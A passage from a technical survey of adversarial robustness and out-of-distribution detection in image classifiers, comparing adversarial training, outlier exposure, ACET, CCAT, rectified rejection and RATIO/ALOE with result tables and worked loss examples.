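|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28.2 → 77.9 | 15.6 → 55.2 | 8.9 → 9.4 | 18.5 → 71.9 |
| VOC12 | 17.8 → 65.3 | 25.3 → 61.4 | 10.8 → 63.5 | 23.4 → 68.7 |
| ImageNet | 24.7 → 72.8 | 22.2 → 58.6 | 7.3 → 46.0 | 31.1 → 68.6 |
| Internet photographs | 30.3 → 70.9 | 14.0 → 52.9 | 76.5 → 73.1 | 24.6 → 57.6 |
| Gaussian noise | 13.3 → 99.9 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 93.7 |
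| Uniform noise | 12.1 → 100.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 99.9 |

Outlier exposure went from accepting 31.1% of ImageNet photographs to accepting 68.6%, and ODIN went from 24.7% to 72.8%. A detector that guessed at random would accept 95% at this threshold, so both still do better than chance, but neither would be very useful.

The noise results are a poor guide to how much adversarial training harms out-of-distribution detection, even though they look worse still. Outlier exposure also accepted 99.5% of Gaussian noise images with an ordinarily trained DenseNet, a different architecture. Network Agnostophobia, whose loss is very similar, accepted none in either column above.

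Some detectors performed so poorly after ordinary training that adversarial training made them only slightly worse. With Tiny-ImageNet as the training data, ODIN accepted 86.4% of VOC12 images after ordinary training and 88.9% after adversarial training.

Song and colleagues also attacked the OOD images. Their attacker wants a house number, for example, to pass the detector and also receive a chosen label *T*, such as "horse". Within the pixel budget, the attack searches for an image that minimises

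$$\lambda\, D(x) + L(\theta, x, T),$$

where *D* is the detector's measure of unfamiliarity, *L* is the cross-entropy loss for the label *T*, and λ here sets how much the attack concentrates on the detector. They ran between 100 and 1,000 PGD steps, tried several values of λ, and reported the best attack. The next table gives the results for ImageNet photographs, again in per cent and with ordinary training before the arrow. Targeted success is the share of images that pass the detector and receive the chosen label.

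| Detector | FPR, unaltered | FPR, attacked | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 24.7 → 72.8 | 100.0 → 49.2 | 100.0 → 20.0 |
| Network Agnostophobia | 22.2 → 58.6 | 97.1 → 57.3 | 97.1 → 39.7 |
| Mahalanobis | 7.3 → 46.0 | 88.7 → 47.9 | 87.1 → 41.0 |
| Outlier exposure | 31.1 → 68.6 | 100.0 → 65.6 | 100.0 → 32.5 |
| Autoencoder | 53.5 → 53.5 | 82.5 → 53.5 | 82.5 → 25.6 |
| Deep-SVDD | 58.6 → 58.6 | 99.5 → 96.7 | 99.5 → 41.5 |

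Adversarial training helped against this attack. With outlier exposure, it reduced the FPR from 100% to 65.6% and targeted success from 100% to 32.5%.

However, the lower FPRs under attack are partly a product of the attack itself. After adversarial training, ODIN accepted 72.8% of the unaltered photographs but only 49.2% of the attacked ones, so an attacker who cared only about passing the detector would do better to leave the photographs alone. The autoencoder's results are even harder to credit to a better detector, because adversarial training of the classifier doesn't change the autoencoder. Its FPR under attack still fell from 82.5% to 53.5%, which is its FPR with no attack. Presumably the attack now has to use most of its budget to force the label and has little left for fooling the detector. The targeted success rates are therefore better evidence of improvement than the FPRs, which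 are not worst cases.

Song and colleagues call the result a trade-off between OOD detection and robustness, but they do not report clean or robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 images or say whether they attacked the outliers during training. Their results for outlier exposure therefore show that one combination of the two kinds of training worked badly, but not how well a better one could do.

### Both goals measured on the same networks

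Augustin and colleagues measured accuracy and OOD detection on the same networks. For CIFAR-10, they measured robust accuracy under attacks with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 and averaged AUROC over six OOD collections. For worst-case AUROC, they attacked only the OOD images, with an ℓ2 budget of 1.0. All accuracy and AUROC figures are percentages.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | AUROC | Worst-case AUROC |
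|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2 | 0.0 | 94.2 | 1.6 |
| Outlier exposure | 96.4 | 0.0 | 96.5 | 8.7 |
| ACET | 94.1 | 52.3 | 94.7 | 81.9 |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.25 | 94.0 | 65.0 | 92.7 | 42.0 |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.5 | 90.8 | 70.4 | 88.9 | 57.4 |

Adversarial training with ε = 0.5 gave the highest robust accuracy in this comparison but lowered AUROC by 5.3 points. Halving ε to 0.25 reduced that loss to 1.5 points, with robust accuracy still at 65.0%. Both adversarially trained networks also had a much better worst-case AUROC than the ordinary one, although neither was trained on outliers. Their worst-case AUROC was still not far above chance, at 57.4% at best.

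The average covers large differences between OOD collections. With ε = 0.5, AUROC fell from 91.6% to 85.3% on CIFAR-100 and from 96.8% to 93.5% on SVHN, but rose slightly on blurred noise. Apart from uniform noise, the largest losses were on the collections most like CIFAR-10. Outlier exposure did not help with those collections. It raised AUROC from 95.6% to 99.6% on classroom photographs, but AUROC stayed at 91.4% on CIFAR-100 and fell from 91.6% to 89.8% on ImageNet photographs without the CIFAR-10 classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues found a clear gain from outlier exposure on CIFAR-100, though their ordinary network started from a lower AUROC.

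How much adversarial training worsened OOD detection also varied with the training data. In the next table, the smaller and larger ℓ2 budgets are 0.25 and 0.5, except for restricted ImageNet, where they are 1.75 and 3.5. Restricted ImageNet groups some ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, such as "dog" and "frog". The AUROCs in its row are averages of those Augustin and colleagues give for five OOD collections.

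| AUROC (%), by training data | Ordinary | Outlier exposure | Adversarial, smaller budget | Adversarial, larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.2 | 96.5 | 92.7 | 88.9 |
| SVHN | 96.9 | 99.6 | 97.0 | 91.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 84.0 | 91.9 | 79.4 | 75.6 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 92.9 | 98.9 | 85.8 | 83.8 |

On SVHN, the smaller budget did not lower performance. On restricted ImageNet, it lowered performance by about 7 points, even though half the training images in each batch were unaltered.

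These losses are much smaller than the ones Song and colleagues found, but the two sets of numbers are hard to compare because one is an FPR95 and the other an AUROC, and because Song and colleagues trained with an ℓ∞ budget that permits much larger changes. The loss of AUROC also does not have to persist when training includes outliers, since the joint training of Augustin and colleagues reached 95.6% on CIFAR-10.

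### How far ACET's robustness goes

ACET's robust accuracy of 52.3% on CIFAR-10 is surprising because it attacks only outliers during training. Augustin and colleagues suggest that the network learns not to change its confidence in response to meaningless patterns, and that this carries over to in-distribution images. They did not test this explanation separately.

The ACET row also comes from a ResNet18 trained for 100 epochs, while the other networks are ResNet50s trained for 220. The smaller network and shorter training may therefore explain part of the 2.1-point difference in clean accuracy between ACET and ordinary training.

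On SVHN, where every method used ResNet18, ACET had a robust accuracy of 28.8%, compared with 68.1% for adversarial training at ε = 0.5. On restricted ImageNet, with an attack budget of 3.5, ACET had 6.2% and adversarial training had 47.7%. Even on CIFAR-10, ACET's robust accuracy fell to 15.0% when the attack budget doubled to 1.0, compared with 38.2% for adversarial training.

On SVHN, part of the reason may be that the outliers were tiny web images, which look nothing like house numbers. A network can learn to be unsure about such images without learning much about digits. This explanation is less convincing for restricted ImageNet, where the outliers were photographs from the remaining ImageNet classes. To save computation, the training attack there used only ten steps, and this may have contributed. Whatever the reason, ACET alone is not a reliable way to get robust accuracy.

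### Evidence from ImageNet

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, ran a much larger comparison. They took 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet in different ways and tested each with 21 detectors on eight OOD datasets. Since the architecture and the training images were always the same, differences between the networks come from how people trained them. Several are adversarially trained, with budgets from almost nothing to very large. These are some of their results, in per cent:

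| Training budget | Clean accuracy | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.9 | 88.9 | 42.3 |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 73.2 | 87.5 | 48.1 |
| ℓ2, 1 | 70.5 | 86.0 | 51.6 |
| ℓ2, 3 | 62.9 | 79.9 | 65.7 |
| ℓ2, 5 | 56.2 | 74.5 | 71.3 |
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 63.9 | 80.3 | 65.5 |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 54.6 | 70.6 | 73.2 |

Detection gets steadily worse as the budget grows. Small ℓ2 budgets barely affect it, but they allow less change per value than the same budgets on CIFAR-10. These images are 224 pixels on a side, so they contain 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, and the same change to every value gives an ℓ2 length seven times as large. A budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 thus corresponds to 3.5 here, and AUROC had already fallen by 9 points at a budget of 3.

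The measured damage also depends on the metric, and someone who has to set a threshold may notice damage that barely changes the AUROC. At a budget of 1, AUROC fell by only 2.9 points, but the share of OOD images accepted rose by 9.3 points. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) reports similar results for eight adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks. Weak adversarial training had little effect on OOD detection, but at an ℓ2 budget of 1, the error of the plain confidence score was 15.32% worse on a measure called DER99.

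Krumpl and colleagues mainly studied whether more accurate classifiers are better at OOD detection. They found that AUROC rises with clean accuracy up to 76.2%, the accuracy of the standard ResNet-50, and then declines slightly. Most of the networks in the rising part are adversarially trained. The rise is steep for scores based on confidence and modest for some based on distances between features, so how much adversarial training harms OOD detection also depends on the detector.

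The 2026 study mostly confirms the earlier results for adversarial training, using newer detectors and a much larger dataset. It doesn't cover outlier exposure or ACET, because none of its 56 networks was optimised for OOD detection. It also doesn't test attacks on the detectors.

### Why detection gets worse

Song and colleagues attribute the loss to the features that adversarial training produces. They plotted the features from the network's last convolutional layer using t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions. The features of CIFAR-10 images were clearly separate from those of OOD images after ordinary training, but overlapped considerably with them after adversarial training.

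The t-SNE plot illustrates the overlap more than it tests for it, because t-SNE can distort distances. The Mahalanobis results are better evidence. This detector uses only features, and its FPR95 on VOC12 photographs rose from 10.8% to 63.5%, so the damage cannot lie only in how the final layer turns features into probabilities. But these results don't explain why robust features would be worse at separating unfamiliar images, or establish how much of the loss in confidence-based detectors comes from the overlap.

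Adversarial training may also worsen OOD detection by lowering confidence on familiar images. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, found that adversarially robust networks are significantly underconfident, meaning that their accuracy is higher than their confidence. If a network becomes less confident on familiar images but not on OOD images, a confidence threshold will separate the two less well.

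Underconfidence alone is not enough to make a network poor at detecting out-of-distribution inputs. Before comparing confidences, Augustin and colleagues chose a temperature for each network to match its confidence to its accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network with outlier exposure was severely underconfident before this adjustment and needed a temperature of 0.10, which multiplies every logit by ten, yet it had the best AUROC in the table above. The adversarially trained network with ε = 0.5 was slightly overconfident, needing a temperature of 1.11, and had the worst AUROC.

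AUROC depends on how much the confidences of familiar and unfamiliar images overlap, which averages can miss. After the rescaling, mean confidence on CIFAR-10 test images must be close to accuracy, so it was about 96% for the ordinary network and about 91% for the adversarially trained one. Mean confidence on OOD images was 62.0% and 55.8%, respectively. The average gap was therefore about 35 points for both networks, yet their AUROC differed by 5.3 points. More of the familiar images must have had confidences typical of OOD images in the adversarially trained network. Krumpl and colleagues mention a related effect, that adversarial training compresses the margins between logits, but they do not separate it from the loss of clean accuracy.

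Lost accuracy could by itself make out-of-distribution images harder to detect, because classifiers tend to be less confident about images they get wrong. Krumpl and colleagues calculated AUROC separately for correctly and incorrectly classified in-distribution images. Across their networks, the confidence score had an AUROC of 90.7% for the correctly classified images and 67.7% for the misclassified ones.

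Those figures allow a rough estimate of how much the extra mistakes explain. AUROC is an average over in-distribution images, so with accuracy *a* it equals

$$a \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{correct}} + (1-a)\cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{incorrect}}.$$

Accuracy fell by about 20 points between no adversarial training and an ℓ2 budget of 5. If the AUROCs for correctly and incorrectly classified images had stayed at 90.7% and 67.7%, the larger share of mistakes would have lowered the overall AUROC by about 4.5 points. With the gap of roughly 10 points that Krumpl and colleagues report across all detectors, the drop would have been about 2 points. The overall AUROC actually fell by 14.4 points, so most of the loss must come from worse separation within the two groups. Krumpl and colleagues found that AUROC follows the same rise and fall with accuracy in both groups, which means that even correctly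 classified images become harder to tell from OOD images.

Comparisons with other inaccurate networks also make it unlikely that lost accuracy is the whole cause of adversarially trained networks' worse out-of-distribution detection. One network in the study, trained on ImageNet pictures with altered textures, had an accuracy of only 60.2%, but its AUROC was 84.7% and its FPR95 was 47.2%. The adversarially trained network with an ℓ2 budget of 3 was slightly more accurate but had a worse AUROC, 79.9%, and a worse FPR95, 65.7%. Two networks with accuracies of about 69% had nearly the same AUROC: 84.1% for a self-supervised network, which learned its features without labels, and 83.4% for one adversarially trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255. Their FPR95s still differed, at 50.3% and 59.0%. These are single networks that differ in more than their accuracy, so the comparisons don't identify the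 other causes.

Data augmentation, the random alteration of training images, also affects how well an adversarially trained network detects out-of-distribution inputs. Augustin and colleagues compared their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with an earlier one that used the same ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Both had a clean accuracy of 90.8%, and their robust accuracies were within about a point of each other. The average AUROC, however, was 88.9% for their network and 81.8% for the earlier one, a difference they attribute to their more aggressive augmentation. Most of it comes from uniform noise, where the AUROCs were 83.2% and 46.1%. Averaged over the other five collections, they were 90.1% and 88.9%, so the augmentation made little difference on photographs.

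## Deciding whether an attacked image should be classified or rejected

Adversarial training aims for the correct label on every attacked in-distribution image. A system that can reject images can instead reject the attacked ones, and its designer can count each rejection as a success because it avoids a wrong label. This choice determines whether the network should learn to give attacked images high confidence in the correct class or low confidence in every class.

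### Two standards for an attacked image

Suppose a system *f* returns either a class or a rejection, written ⊥. For an image *x* with label *y*, the strict standard is *f*(*x*′) = *y* for every *x*′ within the budget. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, uses a weaker one:

$$f(x)=y \quad\text{and}\quad f(x')\in\{y,\bot\}\;\text{ for every } x' \text{ within } \varepsilon \text{ of } x.$$

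Without the first condition, a system that rejected every image would have a perfect score.

The main argument for the weaker standard is that correct labels under attack are hard to get. Even the best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench mislabels about a quarter of the test images at 8/255, and a wrong label often does more harm than no label. For example, if a bank uses a classifier to read handwritten amounts on cheques, a clerk can read a rejected cheque in a few seconds, but a misread digit makes the bank pay the wrong sum.

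Rejection is less safe when nobody is ready to take over. In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) describe a self-driving system that rejects an altered "speed limit 60" sign, so a person has to step in and adjust the speed. An attacker who can easily trigger such rejections can put the system out of service without causing a wrong label. Rejection can also be wasteful. In *Using Reed-Muller Codes for Classification with Rejection and Recovery*, Fentham, Parker and Ryan (2023) object that existing methods reject weakly altered images that a classifier could have labelled correctly.

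One way to decide for a given application is to assign a penalty to rejection. *ATRO* (2020) does this for two classes, with a penalty of 1 for a wrong label and *c* for a rejection, where *c* lies between 0 and 1/2. At *c* = 0, the system can reject everything without penalty. At 1/2 or above, it has no reason to reject, since guessing at random between the two classes gives an average penalty of 1/2. A label that is right with probability *p* has an expected penalty of 1 − *p*, so rejection is better whenever *p* is below 1 − *c*. The value of *c* is close to 0 for the cheque reader and much higher for the car.

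### How CCAT lowers confidence under attack

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, designed their method, CCAT, for the weaker standard. They note that adversarial training often fails just outside the budget used in training. It teaches the network to predict the right class with high confidence everywhere within the budget, and they suspect this is hard to extend because the space beyond also contains other classes. Predicting equal probabilities makes sense almost anywhere, so they train the network to become less confident as the perturbation grows, and rely on its confidence staying low for larger changes and for other kinds of change.

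Half of each batch consists of unaltered images with their ordinary labels. The other half consists of attacked images *x* + δ, for which the target is a mixture of the true label and the uniform distribution over the *K* classes:

$$\tilde y = \lambda(\delta)\,\mathrm{onehot}(y) + \big(1-\lambda(\delta)\big)\frac{1}{K}, \qquad \lambda(\delta) = \Big(1-\min\big(1,\tfrac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\varepsilon}\big)\Big)^{\rho}$$

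Here onehot(*y*) gives the true class a probability of 100%, and ρ sets how fast the target moves towards uniform. The loss is the cross-entropy between this target and the network's output. With ten classes and ρ = 10, the value Stutz and colleagues used, the targets for the horse photograph are:

| Largest pixel change | λ | Target for horse | Target for each other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 0% |
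| ε/2 | 0.001 | 10.1% | 9.99% |
| ε | 0 | 10% | 10% |

At half the budget the target is already nearly uniform, whereas with ρ = 1 the target for horse would still be 55%. Most of the drop comes much earlier. The CIFAR-10 budget was 0.03, or 7.65 on the 0-to-255 scale, and a change of 1 on that scale lowers the target for horse to 32%. Stutz and colleagues wanted the steep drop because it leaves the confidence low and nearly flat at the edge of the budget.

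The attack in training also has to change. Ordinary adversarial training lowers the probability of the true class, which could produce an image with 1% for horse and 11% for each of the other nine classes. The loss on that image is high, but it is harmless to a system that rejects low confidence. CCAT's attack therefore maximises the probability of the most likely wrong class:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\max_{k\ne y}\;p_k(x+\delta)$$

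The attack is PGD with momentum and backtracking, run for 40 steps during training. If a step does not raise the objective, the attack discards it and continues with a smaller step size. ACET also trains the classifier to have low confidence on images attacked to raise that confidence, but its attacks start from images that belong to none of the classes.

Stutz and colleagues used 1,000 held-out images to set the confidence threshold for rejection at test time, so that it rejects at most 1% of the correctly classified, unaltered ones. For SVHN, the threshold was about 60%.

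The CCAT paper also gives a small example in which CCAT avoids the loss of clean accuracy that adversarial training causes. Two points with different labels lie exactly ε apart on a line, so an attack can move each onto the other. Adversarial training then trains the classifier to give both labels at both points. At best, the classifier gives the more common label everywhere, so if the rarer point makes up 30% of the data, the error is 30%. Under CCAT, the attacked copy has a 50/50 target, which favours neither class, so the classifier learns the label of the unaltered point and the error is zero. Photographs of different classes are probably seldom this close at the usual values of ε, so the example may not explain much of the gain on real images.

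### Results on attacks not used in training

Stutz and colleagues trained small ResNet-20 networks with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03, then attacked them in other ways, including with an ℓ1 budget, which limits the sum of all the changes, and an ℓ0 budget, which limits how many values may change. Every network, including the adversarially trained ones, could reject images under the same 1% rule. For each type of budget, they ran up to seven attacks, some with as many as 50 restarts, and counted an image as a failure if any run produced a wrong label that passed the threshold. The error is the share of failures among images with at least one accepted version within the budget. The unaltered image counts as a version within the budget, so few images are excluded.

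| Error after rejection (%) | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | CIFAR-10, CCAT | SVHN, adversarial training | SVHN, CCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 18.3 | 6.7 | 4.6 | 2.1 |
| ℓ∞, 0.03 (used in training) | 59.9 | 68.4 | 48.3 | 39.1 |
| ℓ∞, 0.06 | 90.3 | 92.4 | 87.1 | 53.1 |
| ℓ2, 2 | 98.3 | 52.2 | 99.5 | 29.0 |
| ℓ1, 24 | 98.0 | 58.8 | 99.8 | 31.7 |
| ℓ0, 10 | 72.3 | 23.0 | 89.4 | 3.5 |
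| Three-pixel border altered freely | 79.6 | 66.1 | 26.0 | 3.7 |
| Attacked noise (share accepted) | 72.5 | 0.0 | 81.0 | 0.0 |

On SVHN, CCAT did better in every row. On CIFAR-10, it did worse against the attack used in training and no better when that attack's budget was doubled. However, its error against ℓ2, ℓ1 and ℓ0 attacks was far lower. A much larger network trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, had an error of only 43.5% against the ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 0.03.

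The gain in clean accuracy is easier to accept, since it doesn't depend on the strength of an attack. Without rejection, CCAT classified 89.9% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, against 80.6% for adversarial training and 91.7% for ordinary training. Some of CCAT's lead over adversarial training comes from the unaltered images in its batches. A fairer comparison is adversarial training with batches in which half the images are unaltered, which reached 83.4%.

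In the last row of the table, which covers OOD images, the attack starts from random noise and raises the classifier's confidence. CCAT accepted none of the resulting images, although it never trains on outliers. However, noise is an easy case, and ACET's low confidence on noise did not carry over to classroom photographs.

### Attacks aimed at the threshold

CCAT's robustness depends on its confidence threshold, so an attacker needs only one wrong answer confident enough to pass it. In the original SVHN results, the most successful of 84 attack runs gave an error of 23.6%, but all the runs together gave 39.1%. For adversarial training on batches in which half the images were unaltered, the errors were 52.1% and 56.0%. Stutz and colleagues interpreted the larger gap for CCAT as a sign that it is harder to attack. The gap also means that every individual run missed many of the failures, and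 a better attack might have found more.

Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, tested CCAT on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and a threshold that rejects at most 5% of correctly classified images. CCAT's accuracy on the accepted images was 51.7% under PGD with 100 steps, but 34.2% under an attack that tries each wrong class as a target. For TRADES, accuracy fell only from 57.6% to 53.7% between the same two attacks. Both attacks were designed only to change the label, not to get past the rejection threshold, so they are not the worst case for CCAT.

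Chen and colleagues did take the threshold into account. For each wrong class, their attack maximises that class's probability with 200 PGD steps, five random restarts and several step sizes. They combined it with AutoAttack. The next table gives the percentage of images that fail the weaker standard. Both methods reject images whose confidence falls below a threshold, which is set to reject 1% of correctly classified clean images on MNIST and 5% on the other datasets. In each pair, the training budget comes first, followed by a larger one.

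| Training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 and 16/255 | SVHN, 8/255 and 16/255 | MNIST, 0.3 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 50.0 / 89.5 | 53.9 / 88.2 | 8.4 / 100.0 |
| CCAT | 72.3 / 91.2 | 54.7 / 94.5 | 16.8 / 24.5 |

CCAT lost its advantage on SVHN when Chen and colleagues tested it. Its error at the doubled budget was 53.1% in the original evaluation and 94.5% in theirs, and the small differences in budget and counting method cannot explain the increase. Its resistance to larger changes held up only on MNIST. Chen and colleagues used only ℓ∞ attacks, so the better results for ℓ2, ℓ1 and ℓ0 still rest on the original attacks, which is a reason to be cautious about those results.

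These figures never count rejecting an altered image as a failure. Chen and colleagues also counted a rejection as a failure when the change was at most 5% of the budget. CCAT's failure rate then rose to 100% on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, while adversarial training with a confidence threshold stayed at 50.1% on CIFAR-10. But 5% of the CIFAR-10 budget is only 0.4 on the 0-to-255 scale, and saving the image with whole-number pixel values would remove a change that small. The MNIST result is more worrying in practice. CCAT rejected only 1.82% of the unaltered test images, but for 99.3% of them it rejected some version with changes of at most 0.02, or about 5 on the same scale. Rejecting images after such small changes would be a serious defect in the self-driving car. This behavior is close to what CCAT is trained to do, since with the MNIST budget of 0.3, the target for the true digit is already down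 to 55% at a change of 0.02.

### Why robust rejection is nearly as hard as robust classification

It seems natural that noticing an attack should be easier than seeing through it. Tramèr proves that the difference is limited. Given a system that meets the weaker standard at budget ε, he builds a classifier that meets the strict one at ε/2, for at least as many images. The classifier works as follows:

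1. Run the system on the received image. If it returns a label, give that label.
2. If it rejects the image, search within ε/2 of the received image for one that it accepts, and give the label of that one. If there is none, guess.

Suppose the received image is our horse with a change of at most ε/2, and the system meets the weaker standard for this horse at ε. If the system accepts the received image, the label must be "horse". If the system rejects the image, the search must find an accepted one, because the original photograph is accepted and lies within ε/2 of the received image. Any image the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, so its label is also "horse".

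The theorem does not provide a usable classifier, because nobody knows how to carry out the search reliably for a neural network. Tramèr argues that the result still matters, because a lack of training data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computation does, and his construction needs no extra data. This argument is a judgement about current methods, not part of the proof. If someone found a way to turn unlimited computation at test time into robustness, a good detector would no longer imply anything surprising.

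He uses the theorem mainly to check published claims. One CIFAR-10 detector had a claimed robust accuracy of 75% with rejection at an ℓ2 budget of 2.9. This implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at a budget of 1.45, where the best existing classifier had 30%. Of the 14 detectors he examined, 12 implied classifiers far better than any known at the time, and most of the 14 had never been tested against an attack designed to evade them.

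CCAT was not among the 14, but the same check can be applied to it. Its error of 52.2% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 budget of 2 implies a classifier with roughly 48% robust accuracy at a budget of 1. The classifiers in Tramèr's comparison had 66% at 0.85 and 36% at 1.35, so 48% is possible, though high for a small network trained only on ℓ∞ attacks.

Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a system that meets the weaker standard at ε. This system rejects an image whenever the classifier gives a different label to some other image within ε/2 of it. It also rejects unaltered images near a boundary between classes, so its clean accuracy can fall to the classifier's robust accuracy. Results for provable defences closely match the factor of two. In Tramèr's comparison, the best certified classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, and a certified detector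 had 37% at 8/255.

### Rejecting only the likely mistakes

A system can also aim for the correct label under attack and keep rejection for the images it probably gets wrong. Pang and colleagues do this with rectified rejection. They train the classifier on attacked images with their correct labels, as in adversarial training, and add a small second output *A*(*x*) between 0 and 1 that scales the confidence down:

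$$\text{rectified confidence} = A(x)\cdot\max_k p_k(x)$$

Training pushes this product towards the probability of the true class. Suppose an attacked horse gets 60% for deer and 30% for horse. The ideal *A* is 0.5, which gives a rectified confidence of 30%. If the attack fails and the network gives 60% to horse, the ideal *A* is 1 and the rectified confidence stays at 60%. With an ideal *A*, a threshold of 50% perfectly separates right from wrong labels among images with a confidence above 50%, because a wrong label with more than half the probability leaves less than half for the true class. Pang and colleagues prove that the threshold still works with small errors in *A*. If *A* is within 0.05 of its ideal value, the threshold separates right from wrong labels for every image with a confidence above 52.6%.

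An attacker can look for images on which *A* is less accurate than that. The measured gains from rectified confidence are also small. For an adversarially trained ResNet-18, accuracy on accepted CIFAR-10 images under PGD was 57.3% with a plain confidence threshold and 58.2% with rectified confidence. In tests by Chen and colleagues, rectified rejection failed on 51.2% of CIFAR-10 images, slightly more than the 50.0% for adversarial training with a plain threshold. It avoided CCAT's problem with tiny changes, however, since counting those rejections as failures raised its failure rate only to 51.3%.

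Chen and colleagues got better results from a practical version of Tramèr's second construction. Their system runs a short PGD attack on each image and rejects the image if the label changes. They chose the attack's search radius so that the system rejects about 5% of correctly classified clean images. On CIFAR-10, this radius is 0.0055, or about 1.4 on the 0-to-255 scale. Adding the check to ordinary adversarial training reduced failures at 8/255 from 50.0% to 43.3%, and the figure did not change when rejecting an image after a tiny change also counted as a failure. They designed both the defence and the attacks on it, so an independent test would be valuable. The check also slows every prediction, because it needs ten forward and backward passes in addition to the two forward passes that compare the labels.

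## Training on attacked in-distribution images and attacked outliers together

Joint training usually keeps the strict standard for in-distribution images and lowers confidence only on images outside the classes. Two groups published nearly the same procedure in 2020. RATIO (Robustness via Adversarial Training on In- and Out-distribution), by Augustin and colleagues, uses ℓ2 budgets. ALOE (Adversarial Learning with inliner and Outlier Exposure), which Chen, Li and colleagues introduced in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, uses an ℓ∞ budget.

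### The joint objective

Both methods minimise the sum of an adversarial training loss and an ACET loss. For *K* classes,

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\text{labelled}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon_{\text{in}}} -\log p_y(x+\delta)\Big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\text{outliers}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon_{\text{out}}} -\tfrac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x'+\delta)\Big].$$

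Setting λ to zero leaves ordinary adversarial training. Setting ε<sub>in</sub> to zero gives ACET, and setting ε<sub>out</sub> to zero gives adversarial training with plain outlier exposure.

On CIFAR-10, one training step of RATIO goes as follows.

1. Draw 128 labelled images and 128 outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images.
2. Attack the labelled images with seven PGD steps, within an ℓ2 budget of 0.25 or 0.5. The attack raises the largest wrong logit relative to the correct one. Augustin and colleagues found that, with so few steps, this increases the cross-entropy more than following the gradient of the cross-entropy itself.
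3. Attack the outliers with 20 to 40 PGD steps, within an ℓ2 budget of 1.0. This attack raises the cross-entropy between the network's output and the uniform distribution.
4. Run both altered batches through the network, compute the two cross-entropy losses, add them with the weight λ, and update θ once.

A small example with three classes (horse, deer and dog) and λ = 1 shows how the losses combine. Suppose the network gives an attacked horse a probability of 0.6 for "horse". Its loss is −log 0.6 = 0.511. An attacked house number gets 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so its loss is

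$$-\tfrac{1}{3}(\log 0.7 + \log 0.2 + \log 0.1) = 1.423.$$

The total loss is 1.934. The outlier loss cannot fall below log 3 = 1.099, so training can reduce the total by at most 0.835, with 0.511 from the horse image and 0.324 from the house-number image. The update raises the horse logit on the horse image and lowers the largest logit on the house-number image.

Before the attacks, the network might have given the horse 0.9 and the house number 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The total would have been 1.213, which is 0.115 above the minimum, so training on the unaltered images would have corrected little.

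The outlier attack maximizes the cross-entropy to the uniform distribution. An attacker who wants a house number to pass a confidence threshold needs one large probability, but this loss also grows when one probability becomes very small. Probabilities of 0.499, 0.499 and 0.002 give a loss of 2.53, far above the 1.423 in the example, but a confidence of only 50%. Training can still succeed, because if the loss stays close to its minimum for every perturbation within the budget, the probabilities are nearly equal and the confidence is low.

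### The weight and the two budgets

Augustin and colleagues interpret λ as the ratio of OOD to in-distribution images that the classifier will receive in use. λ = 1 means the two are equally common, and λ = 0.5, the value in ALOE, means one OOD image for every two in-distribution images.

The weight λ affects confidence wherever the labelled images and the outliers overlap. Without attacks, the probabilities that minimise the joint loss are the mixture that CCU builds into its architecture. For example, an image might be equally likely under both distributions and certain to be a horse if it came from CIFAR-10. With ten classes, the loss-minimising probability for "horse" is then 55% at λ = 1 and 70% at λ = 0.5.

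A network trained this way will therefore be underconfident on in-distribution images alone. On CIFAR-10 test images, the confidence of RATIO with ε<sub>in</sub> = 0.25 differed from its accuracy by an average of 20.0 points. On an equal mixture of CIFAR-10 images and outliers with random labels, the difference was 6.6 points. Adversarial training with a budget of 0.5 had a smaller difference on CIFAR-10 alone (1.1 points) but a larger one on the mixture (24.2). Augustin and colleagues corrected RATIO's underconfidence with a temperature of 0.43, which reduced the difference on CIFAR-10 to 2.7 points. Anyone who sets a fixed confidence threshold, such as 50%, should make this correction first or choose the threshold afterwards.

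The budget for in-distribution images can differ from the budget for outliers because changes to in-distribution images must be too small to alter the true class. Augustin and colleagues checked this limit by changing images to raise robust networks' confidence in a chosen class. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, recognisable features of that class appeared when the change had an ℓ2 length of only 1.0, so they question whether it makes sense to demand robustness to larger changes.

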